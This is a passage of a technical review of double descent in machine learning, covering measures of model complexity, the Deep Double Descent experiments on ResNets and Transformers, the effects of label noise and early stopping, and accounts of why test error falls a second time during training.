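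This procedure fits only n weights, however many features the model has. Extra features change the directions being fitted. In the digit experiment, they raised the smallest singular values, which reduces how much the fit amplifies noise. Curth and colleagues varied the number of fitted directions and the number of surplus features separately. Test error fell and then rose as the number of directions grew, but it fell steadily as they added surplus features to a fixed number of directions. When they alternated between increasing the two, test error had several peaks, some at more than 10,000 features.

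So a second descent does not require interpolation. This criticism is stronger for forests, where the experimenter chooses when to switch from adding leaves to adding trees. In minimum-norm regression, the change happens automatically when the number of features reaches the number of examples.

### Effective parameters

As an alternative to counting weights, Curth and colleagues measure how much a prediction depends on individual training labels. Each of these regression, forest and boosting models predicts a weighted sum of the labels,

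prediction = c₁·y₁ + c₂·y₂ + … + cₙ·yₙ,

where the multipliers c depend on the input. The effective number of parameters is n times the average, over a chosen set of inputs, of c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ². With 100 training examples, a model that always predicts the average label has one effective parameter. A model that copies the label of the nearest example has 100, and one that averages the nearest five has 20.

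The number of effective parameters depends on the inputs chosen to measure it. For the new input (1, 1), the earlier regression with training inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) predicts −9·y₁ + 10·y₂, which gives 2 × (81 + 100) = 362 effective parameters. On the training inputs, where the model returns each label, the number is 2.

The equal-variance regression with 100 examples in the previous section has a noise variance of 1, so its measure on new inputs is 100 times the variance in that section's table.

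| Features | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 3.01 |
| 1000 | 100 | 11 | 3.71 |

On new inputs, the measure peaks near the threshold and then falls. Curth and colleagues found the same pattern for random features, forests and boosting on the digits. When they plotted test error against this measure, the double descent curves became U-shaped, but they did not merge into a single curve. In the table, the models with 50 and 200 features have almost the same effective number of parameters, but the 200-feature model has three times the error.

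The distinction between training inputs and new inputs also helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent. In much of their early theory, they tested models on the training inputs with freshly drawn labels. Every perfect fit makes the same predictions on those inputs, so once a model fits perfectly, making it larger can't improve its results on this test.

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the measure on new inputs tracks test error by construction. They prove that if the labels are pure noise with variance s²,

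expected test error = s² × (1 + effective parameters / n).

Real labels also contain a signal, so bias matters too, which is why the models with 50 and 200 features can have such different errors. But in linear regression, the measure is a rescaled version of the variance term in the bias–variance formula, so its fall past the peak describes the second descent without independently explaining it. The measure is still useful in practice because it requires no labels for the new inputs. When Curth and colleagues compared boosting models that all fitted the training data, the one with the fewest effective parameters also had the lowest test error.

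### Effective parameters in neural networks

A neural network's prediction is not a simple weighted sum of the training labels, but *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) approximates it one training step at a time. A small step changes the prediction almost in proportion to the change in the network's weights. With squared loss, the change in the prediction is a weighted sum of the differences between the labels and the current predictions. Adding up all the steps gives a weighted sum of the labels, plus a term that depends on the starting weights.

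Jeffares and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs, and test error showed double descent as the networks became wider. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising on the training images but fell on the test images. This supports the size claim for networks that learn their own features, if "simpler" means less sensitive to individual labels. The link to variance is looser than in linear regression because the labels affect training, which determines the multipliers.

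### Effective dimensionality

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, instead count the directions in which the training data determine the weights. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the curvatures of the training loss along perpendicular directions in the space of weights. Then

effective dimensionality = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + …,

where z is a positive constant. A direction with high curvature adds almost 1, and a flat one adds almost 0. Curvatures of 100, 10 and 0.01 with z = 1, for example, give a total of 1.9. The measure is a form of sharpness, so it depends on how the weights are scaled. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only networks that use their weights in the same way.

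Among image networks with almost no training loss, they found that wider ones had lower effective dimensionality and lower test loss. Their explanation is that a model that can only just fit the data depends on precise weight settings, while a larger one has more flat regions that also fit. Wilson adds that these regions take up a larger share of weight space as networks grow, so training is more likely to end in one. Belkin and colleagues instead propose that the method selects the smallest-norm fit, even if such fits are rare. Wilson also reports that larger networks can compress to smaller files after training, which would make them simpler by description length, but considers the reason an open question.

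The measure works less well for linear regression. Curth and colleagues point out that as z approaches 0, the measure approaches the number of directions that the data determine, which stays at n past the threshold. A fixed positive z doesn't solve the problem. With the single training input (1, 2), half the squared error has a curvature of 5 along that input, so the measure is 5/(5 + 1) = 0.83 for z = 1. Adding a third feature with value 2 raises the curvature to 9 and the measure to 0.90, although it lowers the norm of the fit.

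In ordinary least squares, adding a feature never lowers any of these curvatures. Yet Maddox and colleagues report that effective dimensionality falls after the threshold in a linear example with 200 data points, 20 informative features and a growing number of random ones. That fall presumably depends on rescaling the features, the loss or z as the model grows.

### A measure based on similar features

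Allerbo and Schön distinguish the complexity of a model, meaning the range of functions it could produce, from the complexity of the function it has learned. To measure the first, they compare the model's features for different pairs of inputs:

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the two feature vectors).

Features of (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, so this pair gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A pair gives 0 if its features point the same way, because the model can't change one prediction without changing the other, and 1 if they are perpendicular, because the model can set the two predictions independently. For a neural network, the features are the rates at which the output changes with each weight. These rates change during training, so Allerbo and Schön average the measure over the training steps, counting a step more heavily if it lowers the loss more.

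They then repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments. The new measure kept rising as random Fourier feature models and random forests grew, so double descent remained when this measure replaced the original axis. With neural networks and boosting, the measure eventually fell and double descent disappeared.

Allerbo and Schön also suggest that the peak for networks on digits may be an artefact of the change in starting weights at the threshold. When they repeated the experiment, the second descent began exactly at that change. But Belkin and colleagues still saw the peak when every network started from random weights. A change in starting weights also can't explain the double descent that Allerbo and Schön found over the number of hidden units in networks trained on cats and dogs, because those networks all started from random weights. That peak vanished only when they changed the horizontal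 axis.

As trees are added to a forest, this measure rises while effective parameters fall. Suppose two images share a leaf in half of the trees. For a single tree, the squared cosine is either 1 or 0, and it averages 0.5. In a large forest the cosine itself is 0.5, so its square is 0.25, and the complexity of the pair rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Now suppose each of four trees predicts the label of a new image by copying the label of a different training image. Averaging the trees gives each copied label a multiplier of 1/4, so the sum of the squared multipliers falls from 1 to 1/4. Adding trees therefore makes the forest more flexible but less sensitive to any single label.

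### What "complexity" refers to

The table below shows how each measure changes as models grow past the peak.

| Measure | More random features | More trees | Wider networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Roughness of the fitted function | Falls | Falls | Not measured |
| Effective parameters on new inputs | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Effective dimensionality | Disputed | Does not apply | Falls |
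| Feature-similarity complexity | Rises | Rises | Falls |

The word "artefact" makes the disagreement between Belkin and colleagues and their critics sound larger than it is. Both sides agree that test error can fall, rise and fall again as the number of parameters grows, and that this number is a poor guide to how the fitted function behaves. Belkin and colleagues use it to define the capacity of a class of functions, and their explanation depends on larger classes containing smoother fits. Curth and colleagues' account of random features describes the same minimum-norm solutions in terms of better directions.

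The remaining dispute is partly about whether "complexity" should describe the class of functions or the function that training selects, and no experiment can settle that. If it describes the class, the second descent shows that a more complex model can predict better even after the classical U-shaped error curve has turned upwards. If it describes the selected function, the larger models past the peak are simpler, and the U-shaped curve can still hold.

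*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little practical relevance, because precautions such as early stopping usually prevent it. The paper also notes that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

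## Deep networks tested by size, training time and amount of data

The neural networks in Belkin and colleagues' experiments had a single hidden layer. In December 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues reported in *Deep Double Descent* that deeper networks also show double descent, both as they grow and within a single training run, and that adding data can make a network perform worse. They measured errors and losses but not norm, smoothness, description length or sharpness, so their results are only indirect evidence that the networks become simpler.

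### The networks and their training

The main experiments used ResNet18, an image classifier with 18 layers. Nakkiran and colleagues varied its width, k, which is the number of pattern detectors in each of its first layers. Later layers have 2k, 4k and 8k detectors, so doubling k roughly quadruples the number of weights. The standard ResNet18 has a width of 64.

The researchers trained these networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing up to 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones. Each wrong label stayed the same throughout training, so a network could memorise it. They trained for up to 4,000 epochs, without weight decay, on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

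Nakkiran and colleagues also trained 5-layer image networks for 500,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, or about 1,280 epochs, with 128 images per step. At width 64, this network has about 1.56 million weights and can reach a test error below 10% on CIFAR-10. They trained the third family, Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to translate German into English from 160,000 sentences or English into French from 200,000. They varied the size of the Transformers by changing how many numbers represent each word, and judged them by test loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next word a higher probability.

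### Effective model complexity

The number of weights can't distinguish between early and late points in a training run, because it stays the same. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define complexity by how much data a training procedure can fit. The procedure T includes everything that turns a training set into a model, such as the network, the algorithm, the number of steps and any weight decay. Its effective model complexity is

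EMC(T) = the largest n for which T's average training error on n examples is at most ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. For minimum-norm regression on random features, this is simply the number of features.

A network can fit more examples the longer it trains, so training time counts as a form of complexity. Suppose a network can fit 5,000 images after 2,000 steps, 50,000 after 60,000 steps and 200,000 after a million. With a training set of 50,000 images, it is below the interpolation threshold after 2,000 steps, at the threshold after 60,000, and far above it after a million. In *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, Heckel and Yilmaz (2020) dispute this account but explain the intuition behind it, which is that a few steps can't move the weights far from where they started and so can reach only a limited class of functions.

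Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis concerns neural networks trained on n examples of natural data. It describes what happens to test error when some change to the training procedure raises the effective complexity:

- If the complexity is sufficiently smaller than n, test error falls.
- If the complexity is close to n, test error may fall or rise.
- If the complexity is sufficiently larger than n, test error falls.

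The hypothesis's middle case covers the rise in test error towards the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues call the hypothesis informal because they can't yet define "sufficiently" or give a principled way to choose ε. Without these, the hypothesis is hard to refute, since any rise in test error near the threshold can count as part of the middle case.

"Deep Double Descent" counts a network as fitting the data if its training error is at most ε = 0.1. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a network that learns every correct label and memorises none of the wrong ones has a training error of 10%, so it already meets this threshold. If 20% are wrong, the network must also memorise at least half of the wrong labels to meet it.

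As the definition suggests, varying weight decay can produce the same curve. Weaker weight decay lets a network fit more examples, and Nakkiran and colleagues found a pattern much like double descent as they reduced it. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) reports the same pattern in a 5-layer network and a ResNet18.

### Larger networks

The table below summarises where Nakkiran and colleagues found a peak in test error, or in test loss for translation. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent.

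| Task | Network | Wrong labels | Peak over size | Peak over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer, SGD | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 5-layer, Adam | None | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18, Adam | 10–20% | Yes | Yes |
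| CIFAR-100 | 5-layer, SGD | None | Yes | No |
| Translation | Transformer, Adam | None | Yes | No |

As network size increased, test error peaked where the networks could only just fit their training data. Changes that made the data harder to fit, such as adding wrong labels, using more examples, or shifting and mirroring images, moved the peak to larger networks. On CIFAR-10 without added wrong labels, the ResNet18s' test error levelled off near this point instead of peaking. OpenAI, where some of the researchers worked, described the peak without added wrong labels as "smaller and easy to miss".

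Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that the peak has the same cause as in linear regression, where the only available fit is very sensitive to noise. To test deep networks for this sensitivity, they trained five on CIFAR-10, each with its own random set of wrong labels, and classified each test image by a vote among them. Voting helped most near the threshold. This supports the explanation, because combining models cancels errors that vary from one training set to another.

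They suggest that past the threshold, stochastic gradient descent finds a good model among the many that fit the training data, "for reasons we don't yet understand". Their experiments don't show how that model differs from the others that fit perfectly.

Test error also doesn't always keep falling past the threshold. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that when label noise is high enough relative to the size of the training set, error rises again in the widest networks, so intermediate widths do best. A stronger penalty on the norm made this rise worse. If these networks are far enough past the threshold, the result contradicts the third part of the hypothesis.

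### Longer training

With 20% wrong labels, the effect of longer training depended on the width of the ResNet18. The smallest networks never came close to fitting the training data, and their test error fell throughout. Medium-sized networks only just fitted the data by the end of training. Their test error fell and then rose, so stopping early worked best. Large networks fitted the data partway through training. Their test error fell, rose to a peak around that time, and then fell again.

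Nakkiran and colleagues mapped test error over both network width and training time. Test error peaked at the combinations of width and time where networks first fitted their training data. The peak over time also appeared with Adam, two versions of stochastic gradient descent and three ways of changing the step size during training.

These results conflict with the common view that a network first learns and then only overfits. In some runs with 10% of the labels wrong, the final test error was lower than the first minimum, so stopping when the error began to rise would have missed the better network. Training a network after it has fitted its data can therefore improve its predictions, but researchers disagree about why.

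### The role of label noise

In the table, the peak over time never appears without wrong labels, although the peak over size sometimes does. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, looked for the share of wrong labels at which the peak over time begins. They trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% wrong labels, repeating each run with ten random seeds. With correct labels, test error fell steadily at every width. A peak began to emerge at 2.5% wrong labels, but it was no larger than the ordinary fluctuations in test error. Above that level, the wider networks showed a clear peak.

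At the standard width of 64, the second descent reached the lowest test error only when between 2.5% and 5% of the labels were wrong. With 10% wrong labels, the first minimum was lower, unlike in some of Nakkiran and colleagues' runs, possibly because the two groups used different training algorithms. *Reproducing deep double descent* describes a small replication with Adam by a programmer new to machine learning. The larger networks finished with test error below their first minimum when 10% of the labels were wrong, but not when 20% were.

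Later work supports the link with label noise. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) noted that in practical settings researchers had seen the peak over training time only with noisy labels, and found that well-chosen weight decay removes it. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) reproduced the peak with label noise and found that it disappeared without the noise. They attribute the peak to a non-standard way of training.

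Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for a task that the network can't represent well. If a fixed formula too complicated for the network to learn determined which labels to change and how, the labels wouldn't be random, because someone who knew the formula could predict them all. But the network would train as if the errors were random, and its test error would follow the same curve. Randomness therefore isn't necessary for a peak over training time, but ordinary tasks with correct labels may not be hard enough in this sense to produce one. None of those in the table did.

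Stephenson and Lee see the minimum noise level as evidence against the hypothesis, which mentions no such minimum. They also offer a counterexample, in which they trained a ResNet18 as usual but, before testing it, replaced its final layer with an estimate of the weights that layer would reach after unlimited training on the current features. The modified network's test error had no peak during training at any noise level from 0 to 40%, and with noisy labels it was lower than the ordinary network's.

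Neither objection refutes the hypothesis as worded, because it says that test error near the threshold may fall or rise, which allows a peak without predicting one. Heckel and Yilmaz raise a more serious problem. They show that test error can fall, rise and fall again during training even in a linear regression with far fewer features than examples, which never comes close to interpolation. They attribute this pattern to different parts of a model learning at different speeds. The hypothesis covers only neural networks, so the linear example doesn't refute it, but the example shows that a peak over time need not be related to an interpolation threshold.

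### More data

Adding training examples raises n but leaves the effective complexity unchanged, so it can bring a large network back to the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks, as in linear regression. More data also generally lowers test error, so the error can rise or fall depending on which effect is stronger.

For 5-layer networks on CIFAR-10, the two effects cancelled out over a range of widths, so quadrupling the data gave no improvement. In German-to-English translation, increasing the training set from 4,000 to 18,000 sentences made some medium-sized Transformers worse. More data helped networks well below or well above the threshold.

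Nakkiran and colleagues point out that these results rule out some theorems researchers might have hoped to prove. For example, a network that learns well from n examples can do worse with n + 1, and making a network wider can also make it perform worse.

### Early stopping

With noisy labels, early stopping usually ends training before a large network has memorised the wrong labels. Nakkiran and colleagues report that many of their double descent effects disappear if each network stops training when its test error is lowest. In the translation experiment, for instance, training on 18,000 sentences was then always better than training on 4,000. This is consistent with their hypothesis, because a network that stops before fitting its data has not reached the threshold. In one exception they found, the test error of ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-100 without added label noise still peaked as width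 increased, even with early stopping.

*Inductive biases stick around*, a blog post about AI safety by Evan Hubinger (2019), argued that double descent shows that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. A commenter called samsamoa objected that the effect appears only when training continues far longer than necessary. According to samsamoa, all realistic projects use early stopping, and with it performance improves steadily with more data and larger models.

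Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but replied that double descent still helps explain why larger models are better. In Hubinger's view, they can fit more data and also have better inductive biases. samsamoa accepted both factors but expected each to improve performance gradually at every size, without a sharp change at the threshold. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah thought double descent was real in some situations but doubted that it occurs in the vast majority of realistic ones.

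The CIFAR-100 exception shows that samsamoa's objection was slightly too strong, but early stopping still weakens the argument from double descent to simplicity. If networks stop training before they fit their training data, their improvement with size can't come from selecting a simpler perfect fit. Larger networks might still have better inductive biases, as Hubinger suggested, or they might just represent the true pattern more accurately.

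Slow training can hide the peak even without early stopping. In *Understanding the Role of Optimization in Double Descent*, Liu and Flanigan (2023) trained random-feature models of different sizes on handwritten digits. The peak appeared only when training reached a low enough loss. Small step sizes, large batches and badly scaled features could each remove it, and training for ten times as many epochs brought it back.

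As in linear regression, the last directions that training fits are those in which noise does the most damage. In these slower settings, producing the peak usually required training for 200 to 400 times longer after training error had reached zero. Liu and Flanigan found similar results for two-layer networks and concluded that double descent is unlikely to be a problem in practice. In these experiments, training longer past zero error made the models near the threshold worse.

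### Particle physics data

Vigl and Heinrich (2025), in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, tested for double descent on simulated particle collisions. In one task, Transformers estimated the momentum of a jet, a narrow spray of particles, from the tracks it left in a detector. The models trained on 40,000 jets for up to 4,000 epochs. Test loss rose to a peak and then fell again, both with increasing model size and with longer training, but the second descent never went below the first minimum.

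Vigl and Heinrich don't mention adding any label noise, so double descent over training time seems to have occurred here without it. The labels are still not fully predictable, because neutral particles carry some of a jet's momentum but leave no tracks. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' view that wrong labels are just one way to make a task hard to fit.

In a second task, three-layer networks sorted collisions into four classes. Test loss showed a second descent during training when the classes had very different numbers of examples, but not when they had equal numbers. Vigl and Heinrich suggest that the imbalance causes the networks to learn some features more slowly than others. The unbalanced training set had 7 million collisions and the balanced one had 800,000, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of training set size.

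Vigl and Heinrich also studied early stopping on balanced classes. When networks trained far past the threshold, test loss peaked at an intermediate network size, and the largest networks were no better than the best small ones. With early stopping, the peak disappeared for three-layer networks trained on 3,000 collisions, and test loss fell steadily as size increased. For 16-layer networks trained on 150,000 collisions, a peak remained even with early stopping, but the largest networks, with up to a billion weights, clearly beat the best small ones. They chose the stopping points using the test data itself, so the losses with early stopping are probably somewhat lower than they would be on fresh data.

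## What changes inside a network during the second descent

Deep networks trained on noisy labels can improve a second time, long after they have begun to overfit. If the simplicity explanation applies here, longer training replaces a complicated fit with a simpler one. A rival explanation is that the network keeps what it has memorised and adds useful patterns that it learns more slowly.

### Shah's objection and Hubinger's reply

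Rohin Shah found it implausible that a network would memorise wrong labels one way and later switch to a less harmful way of memorising them.

Evan Hubinger replied that more training makes more models reachable. At the interpolation threshold, few of the reachable models have zero training error, so the inductive bias has little effect on which one training selects. Later, there are many such models. In Hubinger's view, training selects models almost entirely by their loss, and the inductive bias matters only between models with equal loss.

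Shah answered that a penalty on the weights competes with the loss at every step, so it doesn't act as a tiebreaker. Shah also asked how training breaks the ties if the inductive bias has some other source, and why this has no effect before the threshold.

Hubinger's reply explains why a better fit might be available later, but not why the network would move to it. In linear regression without a penalty, the weights stop at the first exact fit, even if many others exist. Weight decay can keep the weights moving, but the ResNet18s in *Deep Double Descent* showed a second descent without weight decay.

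### Three networks and their mislabelled images

Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, examined the insides of three networks trained on CIFAR-10 with about 30% of the training labels wrong. The networks are fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They have two, four and six hidden layers, with about 4, 9 and 14 million weights respectively. The deepest trained for 100,000 epochs, and the other two for a million because they learned more slowly.

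For the first 100 epochs, the deepest network learned only the correctly labelled images. Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it also learned the wrong labels, and test loss rose. Test loss then fell again until training ended. The network already fitted the wrong labels well when this second descent began, and its loss on them fell slightly further.

To find out how the network fitted both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, Kubo and colleagues compared the activations (unit outputs) that the two kinds of image produced in each layer. For example, they averaged the activations separately for frogs labelled "frog" and frogs with another label, then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A cosine of 1 means that the layer responds to both groups in the same pattern. The cosine fell during training, most in the later layers. The activations for test images that the network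 classified correctly resembled those for correctly labelled training images, and the activations for test images it misclassified resembled those for mislabelled ones.

This separation can't explain the second descent by itself. The separation began at around epoch 1,000, while test loss was still rising and the network was learning the wrong labels fastest. The network with four hidden layers separated the two groups about as well as the deepest one. By the end, both shallower networks also fitted the training data about as closely as the deepest one, but neither had a second descent. Test loss levelled off in one and rose in the other. This is a problem for Hubinger's reply, because longer training should have let these networks reach more fits too.

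During the second descent, a single unit in the deepest network's second hidden layer began to respond far more strongly than the others, eventually exceeding ten times their typical level. Its response depended on what the image showed, not on the assigned label. Kubo and colleagues suggest that this unit helps to compress the general patterns in the images into a small part of the network, so that the rest can memorise the wrong labels. That would be the kind of rearrangement Shah doubted. The evidence is mainly the timing, and similar units also appeared near the end of training in the shallower networks, which had no second descent.

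### Useful patterns that the network learns slowly

A network can also improve without revising anything it has memorised. If it learns some features quickly and others slowly, it soon uses the fast ones to fit noise, which raises the test error. The test error later falls again if the slow features are useful enough to outweigh this harm.

Heckel and Yilmaz derived a formula for this in linear regression with far more examples than features. Leaving out the noise in the test labels, each feature contributes approximately

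S · (1 − r)^(2t) + (s²/n) · (1 − (1 − r)^t)²

to the expected error after t training steps. Here S is the variance that the feature contributes to the correct labels, r is the step size times the feature's own variance, s² is the noise variance and n is the number of examples. The term with S is the signal that the model has yet to learn, and it shrinks with training. The other term is the noise that the model has fitted, and it grows. Their sum is a U-shaped curve, which reaches its lowest point sooner if r is larger.

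The table shows the result for s²/n = 1, a fast feature with S = 1 and r = 0.1, and a slow feature with S = 2 and r = 0.001.

| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 1.97 | 2.47 |
| 40 | 0.97 | 1.85 | 2.82 |
| 1,100 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The total test error falls, rises and falls again, then rises slightly at the end. It is lowest at step 1,100, even though the noise the model fitted through the fast feature is still there. The model has improved only because it has learned the slow feature.

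Giving each feature its own step size can make both curves reach their lowest points together. Multiplying the slow feature's step size by about 145 moves the lowest point of its curve to step 7. The total is then 1.17, compared with the 1.67 the model reached with equal step sizes. Heckel and Yilmaz prove that lining up the curves this way gives the lowest error the formula allows.

In this version, noise affects every feature equally, while Stephenson and Lee assume that it affects only the fast ones. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, get a second descent with no random noise in the labels. The labels depend partly on the slow features, and until the model learns the slow features, their effect on the labels acts as noise when the model fits the fast ones.

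A regression with two training examples shows how test error can fall a second time during training. The true weights are (1, 10), the inputs are (1, 0.1) and (1, 0), and the correct labels are 2 and 1. Starting from zero, training quickly raises the first weight to about 1.5, a compromise between the two labels. The second weight rises slowly to 10 because its feature is small, and the first weight returns to 1 as it does. For a new input of (2, 0), the correct answer is 2. The prediction goes from 0 past 2 to about 3 and then back to 2, so the error falls, rises and falls again.

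In this example, training revises an earlier fit only because the data contain a real pattern it had not yet learned. Random wrong labels contain no such pattern. The revised fit isn't simpler as measured by the norm of the weights, which rises from about 1.5 to 10.

A second descent also requires a moderate difference in how fast the model learns different features. In the model Pezeshki and colleagues studied, a second descent appears when it learns one group of features 100 times faster than the other. At a ratio of 100,000, the slow features have almost no effect within any practical training time, and the test error stays high.

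Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, offers a related account of stochastic gradient descent on a loss that depends strongly on some weights and weakly on others. The weights with a strong effect settle first, and the others settle much later. In between, the weights zigzag across a narrow valley in the loss, and Borkar argues, partly informally, that this raises the training error. In epoch-wise double descent, however, the test error rises while training loss keeps falling, so the argument needs a further step to apply.

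Kubo and colleagues object that differences in learning speed can't explain why a network predicts well after fitting all the wrong labels in its training data. This is a fair criticism of the learning-speed account as a complete theory, because the account explains why test error changes direction during training but not why the memorised wrong labels do so little harm to the network's final predictions.

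### Changing what the network learns, and when

If the second descent happens because layers learn at different speeds, changing those speeds should remove it. Heckel and Yilmaz tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a 5-layer network, they calculated how strongly the predictions respond to each layer's weights at the start of training, and concluded that the final layer learns much faster than the others. Giving that layer a smaller step size removed the peak in test error and lowered the best test error reachable with early stopping. In a ResNet18, using a smaller step size for the later half of the layers also removed the peak.

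Stephenson and Lee removed features that networks learn slowly from the data. They reduced the training images to the 100 patterns that account for most of the variation between them, which kept 90% of the variance but lost much of the fine detail. A ResNet18 could still fit the reduced images with their wrong labels, but its test error no longer showed double descent. It also predicted less well, as expected if the missing detail was useful, although the comparison is imperfect because the test images kept all their detail. There is no obvious reason why a general tendency to move towards simpler fits would depend on that detail.

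Weight decay can be used to test whether the network moves towards smaller weights during the second descent. Pezeshki and colleagues trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 15% wrong labels, averaging over 50 runs. With weak weight decay, test error showed a second descent. With intermediate weight decay, it fell and then rose without falling again. Their linear model behaves the same way, because using the slow features requires large weights, which weight decay prevents. If the second descent were a move towards smaller weights, intermediate weight decay should have helped it.

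Other experiments suggest that much of the extra test error at the peak comes from the final layer. Stephenson and Lee removed the peak by replacing that layer with an estimate of its fully trained version, as the previous section described. Chou and colleagues fitted a new final layer, with a penalty on its weights, to the features a network had learned at each stage of double descent. On correct labels, the new layer was more accurate than the network's own, so the features contained information the network wasn't using.

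The features weren't improving steadily, however. While the network's test accuracy was falling, the accuracy of the new final layer levelled off. By another measure, the classes were becoming harder to separate. Chou and colleagues also report that the mislabelled images came to dominate the updates to the final layer during the recovery. They therefore don't regard the recovery as a sign that the network had found a better representation.

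### Whether the network becomes smoother

Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) give the most direct support for the simplicity explanation in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*. They measured smoothness by how fast the training loss changes when a training image changes slightly, whereas sharpness concerns changes to the weights. They trained convolutional networks of 64 widths without weight decay for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels.

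As network size increased, the rate of change peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell. In networks past the threshold, it also rose and fell during training, along with the test error. This would be expected if training past zero training error selects simpler models, where "simple" means smooth.

Fitting wrong labels more smoothly does not necessarily reduce the harm they do. Gamba and colleagues found that the largest networks predicted the wrong label for a wide range of altered copies of each mislabelled image. This contradicts a common picture of large models, based on polynomials, in which they fit each wrong label with a narrow spike and follow the true curve everywhere else. Gamba and colleagues suggest that large networks do better overall because they also fit the correctly labelled images smoothly, and there are more of those.

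Two further experiments showed that networks can become smoother without predicting better. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 with every label corrupted, the loss around the training images still became smoother as network size increased past the threshold, but test predictions stayed close to chance. In the other experiment, 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 had 80% of their labels wrong. The loss was smoother in larger networks around both correctly labelled and mislabelled images, but test error had a second descent only for the 80 uncorrupted classes.

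The evidence over training time has another weakness. The loss flattens as a network becomes more confident, even if its outputs become steeper. Suppose there are two classes, the network gives the assigned class a score of 3, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−score)). If the score changes at a rate of 1 as the image changes, the loss changes at a rate of 0.047. Doubling all the network's scores makes this score 6 and its rate of change 2, but the loss then changes at a rate of only 0.005. The measure falls by about nine tenths, although the network classifies every image as it did before.

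Gamba and colleagues also measured how often networks of different sizes gave altered copies of a training image the label assigned to the original. Larger networks did this more often, which greater confidence alone would not explain. For training time, they report only the rate of change at the training images, so growing confidence could explain some or all of the fall in that rate.

### Simple patterns first

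Early in training, networks move from simple functions to complex ones. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's success a simpler classifier could account for. If F is the network's prediction, L the simpler classifier's prediction and Y the correct label, their measure is

explained success = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

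where I(F; Y) is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is the information that it still gives to someone who already knows the simpler prediction. If the network has learned nothing beyond the simple rule, the last term is zero.

In one experiment, a network learned to decide whether a CIFAR-10 photograph belonged to the first five classes or the last five. When it first matched the performance of a linear classifier, that classifier explained 80% of its success. A classifier of the same accuracy that made its mistakes at random would have explained only 31%, so the network had first learned something close to this particular linear rule. Later in training, what an 18-layer network had learned could be explained first by a two-layer convolutional network, then by a four-layer one and then by a six-layer one, though these phases overlapped.

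The network also kept the simple rule as it went on to fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear model in which one feature indicates the class and every training example also has a feature of its own. The model memorises each wrong label mostly through that example's own feature, which new examples almost never share. It reaches zero training error and still predicts new examples as well as the noise allows, so noise memorised in this way doesn't need to be corrected later.

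These experiments don't rule out that a network becomes more complex until it fits its data and simpler afterwards. The image tasks had no added label noise, and test performance was roughly flat while the networks overfitted, so there was no second descent to examine. But the slow-feature account doesn't require complexity to fall, because it treats the second descent as a continuation of the earlier progression to patterns that are harder to learn.

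### Which test images the network gains

Suppose a network classifies 70 of 100 test images correctly at its first peak in accuracy, 60 at the low point that follows and 72 at the end of training. The 12 images gained during the recovery might include the ten it had lost, which would be expected if the network had repaired the damage done by memorising the wrong labels. Or they might be images it had never classified correctly, which would suggest that it had learned something new.

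Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025), in *Forget Me Not*, found evidence against the idea that the network undoes its earlier overfitting in the second descent. Most of the test images that their network began to classify correctly in this phase were ones it had also got wrong before test error rose, and it never recovered many of the images it had started to get wrong during the rise. Combining the final network with versions saved earlier in training improved its predictions, which confirms that it had lost something useful. Some form of simplification is still possible, because a simpler fit could also classify the newly gained images correctly.

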